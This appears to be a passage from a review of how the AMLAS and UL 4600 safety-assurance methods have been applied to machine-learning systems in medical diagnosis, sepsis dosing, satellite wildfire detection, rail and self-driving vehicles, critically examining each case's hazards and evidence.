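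Laher and colleagues found no difference at the verification stage, which seems too favourable to the companies. The breast-screening company tries its current model at each new site and recalibrates it on that site's data if necessary. It would then need fresh data to verify the recalibrated model independently, and the review does not establish whether it has any. The risk-prediction company held back 25% of its data for "validation and reporting purposes", whereas AMLAS separates the data for internal tests from the data for final verification.

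Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare if manufacturers also get some specialist guidance. The University of York's account of the wider project, *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)*, likewise reports that AMLAS "aligns closely with actual practice" and that healthcare needs no separate method. This fairly describes daily activities, since both companies already split data, tested models and discussed trade-offs. But neither had linked hazards to targets or targets to data, and a safety argument needs those links.

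The evidence for the conclusion is also thin. Both companies said they could meet the demands of Stage 1, but neither had to prove it. Both companies and York itself supplied co-authors.

### Gaps in AMLAS and the NHS guidance

The workshops also exposed gaps in AMLAS. The method calls for expert advice but does not specify where clinicians should give it. It makes the manufacturer responsible for safe deployment, although a hospital runs the computers and the clinic where the product has to work. It also ends at deployment, and Laher and colleagues wanted further stages for monitoring and modification.

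NHS Digital responded with *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), which manufacturers are meant to read alongside AMLAS. It lists six points at which clinicians can contribute:

- Stage 1: describing the clinical pathway and setting the scope of the safety work.
- Stage 2: writing the ML safety requirements.
- Stage 3: checking whether the data is suitable.
- Stage 6: describing realistic uses and testing the product in clinical practice.

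The list has no entry for Stage 4, where a team chooses between candidate models. In breast screening, this can mean weighing missed cancers against unnecessary recalls, which is as much a clinical decision as a technical one. The guidance recommends involving clinicians throughout and not treating the list as fixed, but a team that followed only the list would leave this choice to its engineers.

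NHS Digital advises the manufacturer and the hospital to agree on who will integrate the product, monitor it and manage changes. A manufacturer that claims it can do this without the hospital's help should be asked for clear evidence.

NHS Digital put monitoring and modification inside Stage 6 instead of adding the further stages that Laher and colleagues wanted. It also has the team set a requirement on data drift in Stage 2 and show in Stage 6 that the product meets it. Drift occurs when live data gradually stops resembling the training data, for instance because the patient population has changed. NHS Digital warns manufacturers not to assume that old records are unbiased just because they come from the intended clinic, since changes in equipment, staff and procedures can each affect the data.

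In the 2025 version of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues add a claim that the team will manage any breach of its deployment assumptions during operation. This narrows the gap after deployment, though they still list monitoring among the method's open questions. The new version also makes the NHS guidance harder to use, because NHS Digital tells manufacturers to cover monitoring under claim G6.3 and modification under G6.8, but in the 2025 argument pattern G6.3 is about integration tests and there is no G6.8.

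English law already gives hospitals a role in safety assurance that AMLAS does not. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes two mandatory standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. The breast-screening company was preparing a safety case under DCB0129 and had told hospitals to complete DCB0160. A hospital's own safety case is therefore a natural place to deal with local hazards.

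### Paige Prostate in an NHS hospital

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument of this kind for Paige Prostate, a commercial product that examines digital images of prostate biopsies. The team came from York, Oxford and Paige, the manufacturer.

The product has two main modules. The detection module labels each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the point most likely to be cancer and displays a tissue map that fogs out everything the module classifies as harmless. The grading module then estimates the tumour's length and Gleason score, which describes how aggressive the cancer looks under the microscope and in practice runs from 6 to 10. Pathologists must click a button to see any of these results, and they make the final diagnosis.

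US regulators had approved the detection module, and both modules had the marks required for sale in the UK and Europe. Jia and colleagues argue that such approvals cannot account for how each hospital will connect a product to its other systems. At the hospital they studied, Paige was not allowed to see patients' identities, so the IT staff had to strip the identities from the slides and reattach them to the results. This created a risk of assigning a result to the wrong patient. To control that risk, the IT staff built a "contextual launch", which generates a separate web link for each patient inside the laboratory's records system.

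The two other hospitals in the project connected the product differently, and one exported its images once a day. Jia and colleagues expect some of these arrangements to be more hazardous than others, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's safety case.

### Five guide words and eight hazards

To find the hazards, the team mapped the route from biopsy to diagnosis and applied SHARD, one of the techniques in the NHS guidance. SHARD is a systematic way to identify how each flow of information could go wrong, using five guide words: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. The team found no hazards under "early", because an early result does no harm. They found five under "incorrect", since a correctly flagged slide can still have a wrong marker, map or grade.

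| Guide word | Hazard | Probability / severity | Overall risk | Compared with the developer's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | H1: software misses cancer on a slide | Low / significant | Moderate | Extra control, risk unchanged |
| Commission | H2: software flags a benign slide | Low / significant | Moderate | Extra control, risk unchanged |
| Incorrect | H3: marker points to benign tissue | Low / negligible | Minor | Extra control, risk reduced |
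| Incorrect | H4: map shows only part of the cancer | Low / minor | Minor | More precise definition |
| Incorrect | H5: map includes benign tissue as well as the cancer | Medium / minor | Moderate | More precise definition |
| Incorrect | H6: map shows only benign tissue | Low / minor | Minor | More precise definition |
| Incorrect | H7: Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium / moderate | Moderate | More precise definition |
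| Late | H8: result is delayed | Low / negligible | Minor | Unchanged |

The team then applied the same guide words to the computer systems, with help from the pathology department's IT manager, to find technical causes. For example, a mismatch between slides and patients could lead to H1 or H2, as could a model error, perhaps on an out-of-focus slide.

Probability is the chance that the software makes a given error, before any pathologist steps in. Severity depends on how the error could affect a patient's treatment. A delayed result counts as negligible because the pathologist can carry on without the software. A false alarm counts as significant because it could lead to unnecessary repeat biopsies.

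The team's risk matrix rates a hazard of "significant" severity and low probability as a "moderate" risk. Significant severity means death or permanent harm, but the team defines a moderate risk as one where only non-serious injury is possible. The label for H1, a missed cancer, therefore understates the harm the team had in mind.

The controls for H1 and H2 are model testing, the contextual launch, user training, instructions that the pathologist must make the final decision, and immunohistochemistry, an extra laboratory stain that helps settle doubtful cases. Apart from model testing and the contextual launch, these controls work only through the pathologist. H2 is also controlled by the marker, which shows the pathologist which tissue to check.

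### What deployment added to the developer's analysis

Jia and colleagues compared their hazards with the log Paige kept during development. H4 to H7 are more precise versions of one general entry in that log, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer". H4 to H6 concern the tissue map, which the version approved in the US did not have. H7 arises because the hospital uses the detection and grading modules together.

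For H1 and H2, the hospital had added the contextual launch but also the risk of mixing up patients, so the team judged that the overall risk had stayed the same. H3 became less risky because the map gives pathologists a second indication of where the cancer is. H8 did not change.

Jia and colleagues conclude that deployment exposed new hazards that could not have been identified during development, and Paterson and colleagues cite the incomplete tissue map as an example. The comparison supports a weaker claim, because Paige's log already covered these errors in general terms, and Paige supplied the map, so its developers could have asked what would happen if it left out some of the cancer. The mix-up of patients, a new cause of two known hazards, is the best example of something that could only have been discovered at the hospital.

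The lower risk for H3 also needs scrutiny, because in an earlier study without the map, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the software correctly flagged the slide but marked a benign spot. Jia and colleagues nevertheless rate the severity of H3 as negligible because pathologists in the current deployment found the cancer anyway. In one case they describe, the marker pointed to benign tissue, but the map highlighted the real cancer, which was 0.6 millimetres long.

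The map is a weaker safeguard than this case suggests, because the same module produces both the marker and the map. If the marker is wrong and the map also highlights only benign tissue (H6), the map will appear to confirm the mistake. Jia and colleagues treat H3 and H6 separately and do not rate the combination. They say they would raise the severity of H3 if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide.

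### From a missed slide to a missed diagnosis

The software assesses each slide separately, although doctors make treatment decisions for each patient. At the hospital in the study, the laboratory cuts three thin sections from each biopsy sample and puts two on one slide and the third on another. Suppose a man has six samples, which make 12 slides, and samples 2 and 5 contain cancer. The software fails to flag the first slide from sample 2.

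- If it flags the second slide from sample 2, that sample still comes up as suspicious.
- If it misses both slides from sample 2 but flags sample 5, the man still comes up as a suspected cancer patient.
- If it misses every slide with cancer, the pathologist can still find the cancer, because pathologists examine the slides themselves. The man goes undiagnosed only if the pathologist misses it too.

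The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Jia and colleagues describe a patient with a false alarm in sample 5 and real cancer in sample 3. The false alarm did not make his diagnosis wrong, because he did have cancer.

This protection has limits. Sections from the same sample look alike, so whatever hides the cancer on one slide may hide it on the next. If the only tumour is tiny and appears on one slide, only the pathologist can catch it when the software misses it. A missed slide can also matter when the overall diagnosis is right. The hospital reports the highest Gleason score from any sample, and the grading module does not grade slides that the detection module has marked as clear. If sample 2 contained the more aggressive cancer, the software's highest grade would be too low.

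### An argument still waiting for evidence

The safety case is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying Paige Prostate in the hospital. Four claims below it cover missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect results and delays. Each of these rests on claims about particular controls, such as that the contextual launch prevents mix-ups.

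Jia and colleagues marked all five claims at the bottom of the diagram as undeveloped. They expected the evidence to come later, from the hospital's safety teams and the wider evaluation. They therefore published the structure of a safety case, with a detailed hazard analysis but no evidence attached to its claims.

The work is also hard to call an application of AMLAS, although Paterson and colleagues describe it as one. Jia and colleagues mention AMLAS once, under related work, as a method for evaluating an ML component during development. Their own method has four steps: map the clinical workflow, identify hazards, analyse risks and write the safety case. They set no ML safety requirements or data requirements, keep no learning log, specify no verification data and use none of the AMLAS argument patterns.

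The published work partly overlaps with AMLAS at either end. Hazard analysis of this kind has to come before Stage 1, and the study of hospital IT systems resembles part of Stage 6. Two of Paterson's co-authors, Jia and Habli, also worked on the prostate study, so they may have had AMLAS in mind. But the published work does not test Stages 2 to 5. It is good evidence that a hospital can analyse the hazards of a product in service, but little evidence of whether AMLAS works for such a product.

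### Results from three hospitals

Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) published the evaluation a year later as *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. The study followed 1,613 cases at three NHS hospitals in a project called Articulate Pro. Pathologists reported 1,049 of them with Paige Prostate and the other 564 without it, as a baseline. Unlike in the breast-screening program, all three hospitals used the same model with no local tuning.

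The project introduced the software gradually. A "second-read" phase followed the baseline and a small pilot. In this phase, pathologists recorded their own diagnosis before looking at the software's. In the last phase, they could look at any time. One hospital could not complete the second-read phase, partly because it took too much time.

Browning and colleagues' results can be used to check several of the ratings in the safety case, although their paper does not go through it hazard by hazard. Jia and colleagues based these ratings on judgement because they had no data on how often each error occurred. The table counts a patient as missed if the software flagged none of his slides. Positive cases include definite cancer and atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a suspicious finding that falls short of a cancer diagnosis.

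| Phase and site | Positive cases missed by the software | Benign cases with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Second read, site A | 7 of 211 | 16 of 39 |
| Second read, site B | 4 of 110 | 6 of 26 |
| Free use, site A | 2 of 269 | 7 of 67 |
| Free use, site B | 0 of 123 | 6 of 34 |
| Free use, site C | 4 of 85 | 0 of 26 |

The patient results fit the low probability for H1 well. The software missed 17 positive cases, 15 of them ASAP, which Paige had not trained it to recognise as a separate category. It missed only two of about 740 definite cancers. These are counts of patients, but H1 concerns slides. For the reasons in the worked example, the software could have missed many more slides without missing the patient.

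The "low" probability rating for H2 looks less secure. The software raised a false alarm for 35 of the 192 benign cases, or 18%, while the safety case defines "low" as rare or remote. One defence is that H2 also concerns single slides, and each patient has eight or nine on average, so the rate per slide could be as low as 2%. The safety case gives no numerical boundary between "low" and "medium". In the team's matrix, a medium probability would make H2 a major risk, which the hospital would have to mitigate.

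The rating for H7 is harder to defend. Jia and colleagues gave H7 a medium probability, meaning that it "can happen but not frequently". But Browning and colleagues found that the software and the unassisted pathologist assigned different Grade Groups (a simplified Gleason score from 1 to 5) in 114 of 281 cases, or 41%. A high probability would make H7 a major risk too.

Much of the disagreement may be harmless. In 18 cases the disagreement was between groups 4 and 5, which rarely affects treatment, and the two grades were more than one group apart in only 26 cases. Specialists also disagree with one another about grades, so the software was not necessarily wrong. But H7 as written covers any difference from the pathologist, which happens often. The team could raise the rating or restrict the hazard to differences that would change a patient's treatment.

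For H8, Browning and colleagues excluded 14 cases because the software was unavailable or slides had not reached it. They calculate a rate of 0.8%, but their total includes the baseline cases, which did not use the software. Without those, the rate is about 1.3%, which still fits a low probability. They acknowledge that they did not record technical faults systematically, so shorter delays may be missing. They also give no error rates for the marker or the tissue map, which leaves H3 to H6 untested.

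### The pathologist as a safety control

The safety case relies heavily on pathologists to catch the software's mistakes, but the study has no independent way to measure how well they do so. It compares the software's result with the final diagnosis, which the pathologist made after seeing that result or with the option to look at it. A false alarm that the pathologist accepted would therefore count as a correct detection, and a case of cancer that both missed would count as benign. A panel of experts working without the software could have provided a separate check, but the researchers decided this would delay patients' results.

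The second-read phase shows most clearly how the software influenced pathologists. They changed their diagnosis or grade in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected treatment. In one of the five, a biopsy that had first seemed benign turned out to show low-grade cancer.

These changes do not show that the software was right each time. Nineteen of them were changes of grade, and the final grade matched the software's in only nine of those. In two cases the software suggested a higher grade than the pathologist, and the final grade was lower than both. A disagreement usually led to a second opinion or an extra stain, and about four in ten cases in this phase received such a review. The study had no comparison group that received the same reviews without the software, so some of the benefit may come from the reviews themselves.

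Requests for immunohistochemistry fell at all three hospitals between the baseline and the last phase, from 39% of cases to 24% at site A, from 26% to 14% at site B and from 40% to 21% at site C. Browning and colleagues present this as a saving and attribute it to greater certainty among pathologists. In the safety case, though, the stain is a control for missed cancers and false alarms. If pathologists skip it because they are reassured by the software's result, the control will be missing when the software has overlooked something. There is no evidence in the study that this harmed anyone, but the hospital should explain in its safety case why the remaining tests are enough.

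The eight pathologists who answered the final survey ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function. Yet in the second-read phase, 11 of the 54 cases with no alarm turned out to be positive, nine of them ASAP and two cancer. In the last phase the figure was six of 120, all ASAP. The software can also change behaviour before anyone looks at its result. In the case of the low-grade cancer, the pathologist had noticed the spot and thought it was probably benign, but waited for the software's result before ordering a stain.

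The eight hazards do not include this kind of over-reliance, which Jia and colleagues discuss as a subject for future work. They recommend regular audits that compare the pathologists' diagnoses with the software's. The title of the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the study did not follow patients long enough to find cancers that both the pathologist and the software had missed. At least two of the three hospitals have nevertheless adopted the software for routine use, so they could now collect that evidence.

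## AMLAS in sepsis treatment, satellites, rail and naval sensing

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research program that recommends drug doses for intensive-care patients with sepsis (a severe infection that makes organs fail). They faced the problem that nobody knows how a patient would have fared on another dose. This makes the program's recommendations much harder to check than software that reads microscope slides, where a second opinion or an extra stain can often settle whether the software was right.

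### Choosing doses for sepsis patients

Doctors support these patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can lead to organ failure and death, while too much can cause bleeding, a stroke or a harmful build-up of fluid. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of doses as the patient's condition changes.

The AI Clinician learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program works out which actions bring the highest total reward. It learned from hospital records of what doctors had done, without experimenting on patients, and received a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and a penalty if not. These records do not label any dose as correct, so the AI Clinician did not use supervised learning, the type of machine learning for which York mainly designed AMLAS.

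Paterson and colleagues identify Stages 1 and 2, scoping and requirements, as the difficult ones. Experts disagree about the right doses in sepsis, and there is no good simulator for finding safe limits without endangering patients. Festor and colleagues therefore worked with clinicians over several rounds to define four hazardous decisions, two of underdosing and two of overdosing. They then counted how often doctors made each one across 984,269 recorded decision points.

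| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B: high blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D: normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

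In scenario A, more than half of the doctors' decisions count as hazardous. Doctors may often have left dangerously low blood pressure untreated, but the definition probably also catches many reasonable decisions. Doctors were more likely to make the "hazardous" choice when the patient was less ill, so they may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Some dying patients also remained in the data despite the team's efforts to exclude them. In scenario B, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. Identifying a hazard therefore required clinical judgement, whereas SMIRK's developers always knew whether a pedestrian was on the simulated road.

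The team added a penalty of 30 points for every hazardous decision and retrained the model. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the model's behaviour. It doesn't measure harm, and it is the same for all four hazards. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly because it was treating low blood pressure that the first version had left untreated.

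Doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions in total. The figures in the table sum to 1,000 more than this, perhaps because some decisions fall under two scenarios. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. Most of that improvement was already present in the original model. Retraining it for safety removed only 1,150 hazardous recommendations, about 6% of its total.

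A penalty makes a hazardous dose less likely but doesn't forbid it. The team had defined the hazards by measured blood pressure, fluid levels and doses, so a simple rule could have blocked them all. That rule would also block legitimate exceptions, such as the haemorrhage patients, so doctors would need to be able to override it.

These counts are also weak as verification evidence. They come from the training data rather than separate verification data, and the team compared the model with doctors without setting a maximum acceptable rate of hazardous recommendations.

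Festor and colleagues say that the model became safer without losing much performance. The estimated value of its dosing decisions fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with 0 for the doctors' decisions. But these estimates depend on the rewards the designers chose, and part of the fall reflects the new penalties. The estimates also rely on predicting from old records what would have happened under doses that nobody gave. The same difficulty kept the team from assessing how patients fared after the decisions it had labelled safe or unsafe.

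The study left out data management and deployment testing, and Festor and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stands. They did visibly connect a clinical hazard to a change in training, which neither company in the mammography review had done. AMLAS helped with this even though the model was trained by reinforcement learning. Its later stages, in which a team must prove that the model is good enough, are harder to apply when there are no correct answers to test against.

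### Spotting wildfires from orbit

The wildfire project came closer to a complete safety case. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) worked with the space company Craft Prospect to design an alert system for Oregon. Eight small satellites would photograph the ground, and a neural network on board would mark the pixels that show fire. The satellite would then send down a text alert of about 5 kilobytes, which can reach the ground before a full image of about 20 megabytes. With NASA's existing satellite service, FIRMS, a fire could in the worst case burn for about 51 hours before anyone received a report.

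The team identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that does not exist. A false alert matters because it can draw crews away from a real fire, and because operators who receive too many may start to ignore them. From these hazards came four requirements for the whole system:

- It must locate a fire to within 200 metres.
- It must report a fire within three hours of its start.
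- It must detect 95% of the fires its satellites photograph.
- It must raise no more than 52 false alerts a month.

The time limit depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how fast it can communicate, so the team did not assign it to the ML component. The other three became ML safety requirements. For example, the team expressed the 200-metre limit as an error of less than six pixels, since each pixel covers 30 metres.

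Hawkins and colleagues based the limits on missed fires and false alerts on the performance of FIRMS. This is a clearer source than the one for SMIRK's 93%, because an assessor can at least ask whether the new system is as good as FIRMS. But the comparison for false alerts is flawed. FIRMS reports about 5,000 fires a month across the United States, of which about 52 are false. Hawkins and colleagues applied the figure of 52 to Oregon alone, so their system could raise as many false alerts in one state as FIRMS does in the entire country.

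During training, the first model missed large areas of fire. The team suspected the labelled images contained too few fires cut off at the image's edge, which are common when a satellite's continuous view is divided into tiles. They reduced the tiles from 128 pixels across to 48 and made the network smaller to match. On 1,000 test tiles, the new model missed eight fires and raised no false alarms.

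The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds, because the team counted a false alarm only if the model's map of the fire-free area had an overlap score below 0.99 with the true map. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so in a tile without fire the model could wrongly mark 23 pixels, or about two hectares, as burning without this counting as a false alarm. By comparison, the smallest fires the system is supposed to detect cover roughly one pixel.

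As expected, false alarms appeared in verification. People from a separate organisation collected images of New Zealand rainforest, North Dakota farmland, Canadian prairie, industrial New England and greater Tokyo. The model failed on every image of Tokyo, with many false detections in each. It failed on only one other image, where it put the fire in the wrong place, and the team could not say why.

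The team responded by recording in the safety case that the model was unsuitable for urban areas. Hawkins and colleagues do not explore whether the training labels caused the problem. They had noted in Stage 3 that nobody had corrected the labels by hand and that some might mark intense heat in cities as fire, so the model may have learned the same mistake. If so, the team could have returned to Stage 3 and corrected the labels, as AMLAS allows. Excluding cities was quicker, but it makes the system of little use when a fire reaches a town.

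The verification images also have a smaller gap. They show fires less than 30 metres long, which are outside the system's scope, and fires more than 100 metres long. The team selected no fires between those lengths, although the requirements also cover them.

### Counting false alerts over Oregon

The model has not flown on a satellite. For the deployment stage, the team ran it on the ground on representative hardware, using real satellite images of Oregon. They had hoped to check its alerts against FIRMS, but the FIRMS images were taken at different times of day, and a fire can spread or go out in between. Engineers therefore inspected the images by eye. Active fire appears bright blue in the bands they used, but some pixels were a darker shade that was hard to classify, so the team counted the errors three times with increasingly strict rules.

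| How strictly engineers judged doubtful pixels | Missed fires | False alerts among 921 detections |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Missed fires stayed below 1% even on the strictest count, well within the 5% allowed. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model met the limit of 52 false alerts on the first two counts and "marginally missed" it on the third, but the third count was 96, nearly twice the limit. The limit also applies to a month of operation, whereas the test covered a set of simulated passes over Oregon, so proportions give a fairer comparison. By proportion, the model did worse than FIRMS on two of the three counts. About 1% of FIRMS reports are false, compared with 3% of the model's detections on the moderate count and about 10% on the critical one.

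Hawkins and colleagues don't rank the stages by difficulty, but the false-alert requirement caused trouble from the start. The hardest part was establishing, in Stage 6, where there were actual fires. They call the result the first fully developed safety case for an ML component, although Borg and colleagues had published one for SMIRK the year before. The safety case by Hawkins and colleagues is especially useful because it includes enough numbers for readers to challenge its conclusion.

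### Siemens: a rover and a regional train

Siemens started with models of the whole system. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, 2023) argues that engineers who look only for failures will miss the hazards covered by SOTIF, the standard the SMIRK team used. The case study is PANORover, a small rover that brakes to avoid collisions. It measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, finds pedestrians with a camera and a YOLO neural network, and combines the results. Zeller considers two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, which closely match SMIRK's.

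The method extends the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Zeller draws a small tree for each component and adds "deficiencies", each of which pairs a weakness with the conditions that trigger it, such as a detector that performs badly in low light. The small trees are part of the engineers' existing model of the rover and are linked by the connections in that model. Engineers can list the smallest combinations of faults and deficiencies that lead to a hazard. For example, if the rover brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, a collision requires both sensors to miss it, but a single false detection is enough to cause an unintended stop.

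Zeller's presentation of the study does not mention AMLAS, so PANORover should not count as an application of it, but a similar analysis could help produce the system safety requirements that AMLAS takes as given. Zeller found the trees useful for dividing work among experts and for showing where a safeguard was missing, but reports no resulting change to the rover. Identifying hazards was the hardest part because the rover works in an open environment, where each new situation can bring new hazards and causes. There was also no way yet to assign probabilities to the deficiencies, so the trees could not show whether a risk was low enough.

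AMLAS does appear in a later Siemens project, safe.trAIn, which worked on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. The project lasted three years and had 16 partners and a budget of €23 million. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) used AMLAS as one of two bases for the machine learning part of their development process and took the rest from railway standards.

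However, they did not adopt its argument patterns. They object that AMLAS is generic because it doesn't start from the particular weaknesses of AI. They point to SMIRK, where even a very restricted setting led to a huge argument that might still be incomplete. Their own argument starts from a list of 22 known concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. For each concern, the team works out what it means for the train, sets a checkable requirement, and chooses a method to produce the evidence at a particular point in development. A lack of robustness, for example, includes poor performance in fog, which matters for a train but hardly for a vehicle inside a factory.

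The list makes a team less likely to forget a familiar problem, but it does not establish that the argument is complete, since Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that nobody claims such lists are complete. Thresholds are also still difficult to set. Zeller and Schnitzer say that the effect of a concern on the safety of the whole train may be impossible to determine clearly, so experts must use judgement. Teams using AMLAS had the same trouble with the thresholds of 93% for SMIRK and 30 points for the AI Clinician.

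Four concerns remained open when the project ended:

- Synthetic data: the team had a theoretical argument for dealing with the differences between artificial and real images, but could not demonstrate that it had overcome them.
- Unusual situations: they lacked a way to find the rare cases in which the detector might fail, and a reliable alarm for scenes unlike the training data.
- Uncertainty: the project did not address how to limit the model's uncertainty or monitor it in operation.
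- Data drift: methods for detecting changes in live data exist, but the team had not applied them to the train.

Better project management would not have solved the first two problems. SMIRK ran into the second when its anomaly detector rejected a construction worker. The last two look more like unfinished work. The team also set aside concept drift, a change in the meaning of what the model sees, reasoning that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is true of people, but the things they ride or leave on the tracks may change.

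### A conference talk on naval sensing

The newest application is the least documented. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) is a programme entry for a talk on 14 April 2026 at a naval technology conference. Electro-optic sensors are cameras and similar devices that detect visible or infrared light. The speaker was Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK. One version of the programme also lists Simon Topping of TKMS ATLAS UK as a speaker, but another lists Topping only as the session's chair, so it is unclear whether both companies took part in the evaluation.

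The UDT entry describes an effort to align a framework for assuring naval sensors with AMLAS. The checks become stricter as the human role shrinks from approving each decision to only supervising, which adds a graded element to an argument-based approach. The framework uses SOTIF to look for unsuitable operating conditions and STPA, a hazard analysis technique, to look for malfunctions. It also includes monitors that watch for faults while the system runs. The entry gives no specific hazards, test results or design changes, and doesn't identify the hardest stage. It shows that defence engineers are interested in AMLAS, but not how well the method worked.

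### York's own assessment

Paterson and colleagues reviewed the applications in 2025 and found "some evidence of applicability" in several sectors, chiefly for supervised learning. They are less cautious about individual cases, writing that Hawkins and colleagues applied AMLAS "in full", although the wildfire model has never flown on a satellite.

They think AMLAS's main strength is that it requires a link between a system's hazards and the requirements on its ML component. They attribute the weakness mostly to how people develop machine learning, because teams ask whether the technology is safe and neglect the system around it. They recommend combining AMLAS with a method that covers the whole system, such as SOTIF or York's own SACE.

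York's projects had this weakness too. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstrators that a York programme had supported, including the AI Clinician and the wildfire system. Only one, on ambulance calls, used a method for studying the wider setting in which people would work with the technology. Preston and colleagues suggest, for example, that automation in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside, an effect that none of the AI Clinician's four scenarios would reveal.

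Few of the published reports are independent. Jia and Habli, two York researchers who helped create AMLAS, co-wrote the AI Clinician study. Hawkins and Picardi, who also helped create AMLAS, wrote the wildfire paper with two engineers from Craft Prospect. The project behind the mammography review was another of the 22 demonstrators, and the prostate study also had York authors. These teams could consult the people who designed the method, which most companies cannot do. This involvement is not a reason to dismiss the results, and the wildfire team published its failures.

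SMIRK is the only detailed application by outsiders and the only one that Paterson and colleagues name as independent. The Siemens train project is also independent, but its engineers used only part of AMLAS and criticised the rest. The naval evaluation appears to be independent, but there are no results to judge. This is a short list for a method whose guidance had been downloaded more than 1,000 times by 2023, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

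Along with questions about metrics and monitoring, Paterson and colleagues leave open how a team can justify its data requirements on safety grounds. In the wildfire project, for example, the requirements called for a "suitable distribution" of images across land types, fire sizes and weather. The team judged the balance to be good, but the hazard analysis gives no basis for deciding how many images of burning farmland would be enough.

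York is now running further case studies to learn whether AMLAS is feasible, whether it produces a clear safety case, and how that case fits into the safety case for a whole system. Paterson and colleagues expect the findings to be qualitative. They leave larger real-world deployments, practical tools and an extension to reinforcement learning for future work. Their method does not yet cover generative models such as chatbots.

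## UL 4600 in the hands of self-driving vehicle developers

Unlike AMLAS, which covers one component, UL 4600 starts with the whole vehicle. Two companies with ties to the standard, Gatik and Aurora, already run driverless trucks on public roads. They are further along in deployment than most of the AMLAS projects but have published far less detail about their safety arguments.

Work on the standard began in 2018. Mobility Engineering Technology traces it to a talk that Michael Wagner, then chief executive of the safety consultancy Edge Case Research, gave a month after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Philip Koopman, then Edge Case's chief technology officer, became the lead technical contributor. Edge Case now helps companies write safety cases and assesses such cases, so its role in the standard's history is relevant to several of the applications.

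### Prompts and exclusions

The current third edition dates from March 2023 and is 291 pages long. Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are points for the developer to consider when writing the safety case. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on a newly paved black road. UL grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that people see the thick document and assume they must do everything in it, when "you only have to do the stuff that matters". A team can depart from a prompt that does not suit its vehicle, but it has to justify doing so.

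Leaving a difficulty out of the operational design domain also creates work. According to UL (2023), the developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk. One of UL's examples is snow:

1. The developer excludes snow from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.
2. Snow that nobody forecast may still fall during a trip, so the safety case has to cover it.
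3. The developer argues that the vehicle can end the trip safely by stopping in its lane.
4. A stopped vehicle is a risk too, so the developer provides evidence that snow is rare enough in that location for an occasional stop to be acceptable.

Under this rule, the wildfire team would have had to justify its decision to exclude cities.

UL limits the standard to driving without human supervision. If a car is designed to give its occupant ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers a fault that cuts the warning short, but not whether ten seconds is long enough. It also covers how a vehicle responds to remote commands, but not whether a person can drive it safely from a distance. A brake assistant like SMIRK, whose safety case depends on an attentive driver, would fall largely outside the standard.

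### A target that the developer sets

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes UL 4600, which defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk, as defined by the safety case. A risk is acceptable if it is low enough to achieve the overall risk set in that safety case. These definitions are circular, so the developer must choose a risk target from outside them and defend it. UL leaves it to law and policy to decide how much risk society should accept.

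One of UL 4600's highly recommended prompts is to add up the risks from all the hazards, because small risks accumulate. If a vehicle has 1,000 hazards and each causes harm once in a billion miles, together they cause harm once in a million miles. The prostate safety case, by contrast, rated its eight hazards one at a time.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a US bill, may set the missing safety target for self-driving trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement, it would require makers of self-driving commercial vehicles to produce a safety case and show that a vehicle is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. UL Standards & Engagement recommends UL 4600 for this, but a developer would still need to find a fair comparison with human drivers on the same roads.

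UL also says its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and it expects teams to add their own points to the lists. A developer could therefore respond to every prompt and still miss a hazard. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledged the same weakness in the list of 22 AI concerns for the driverless train.

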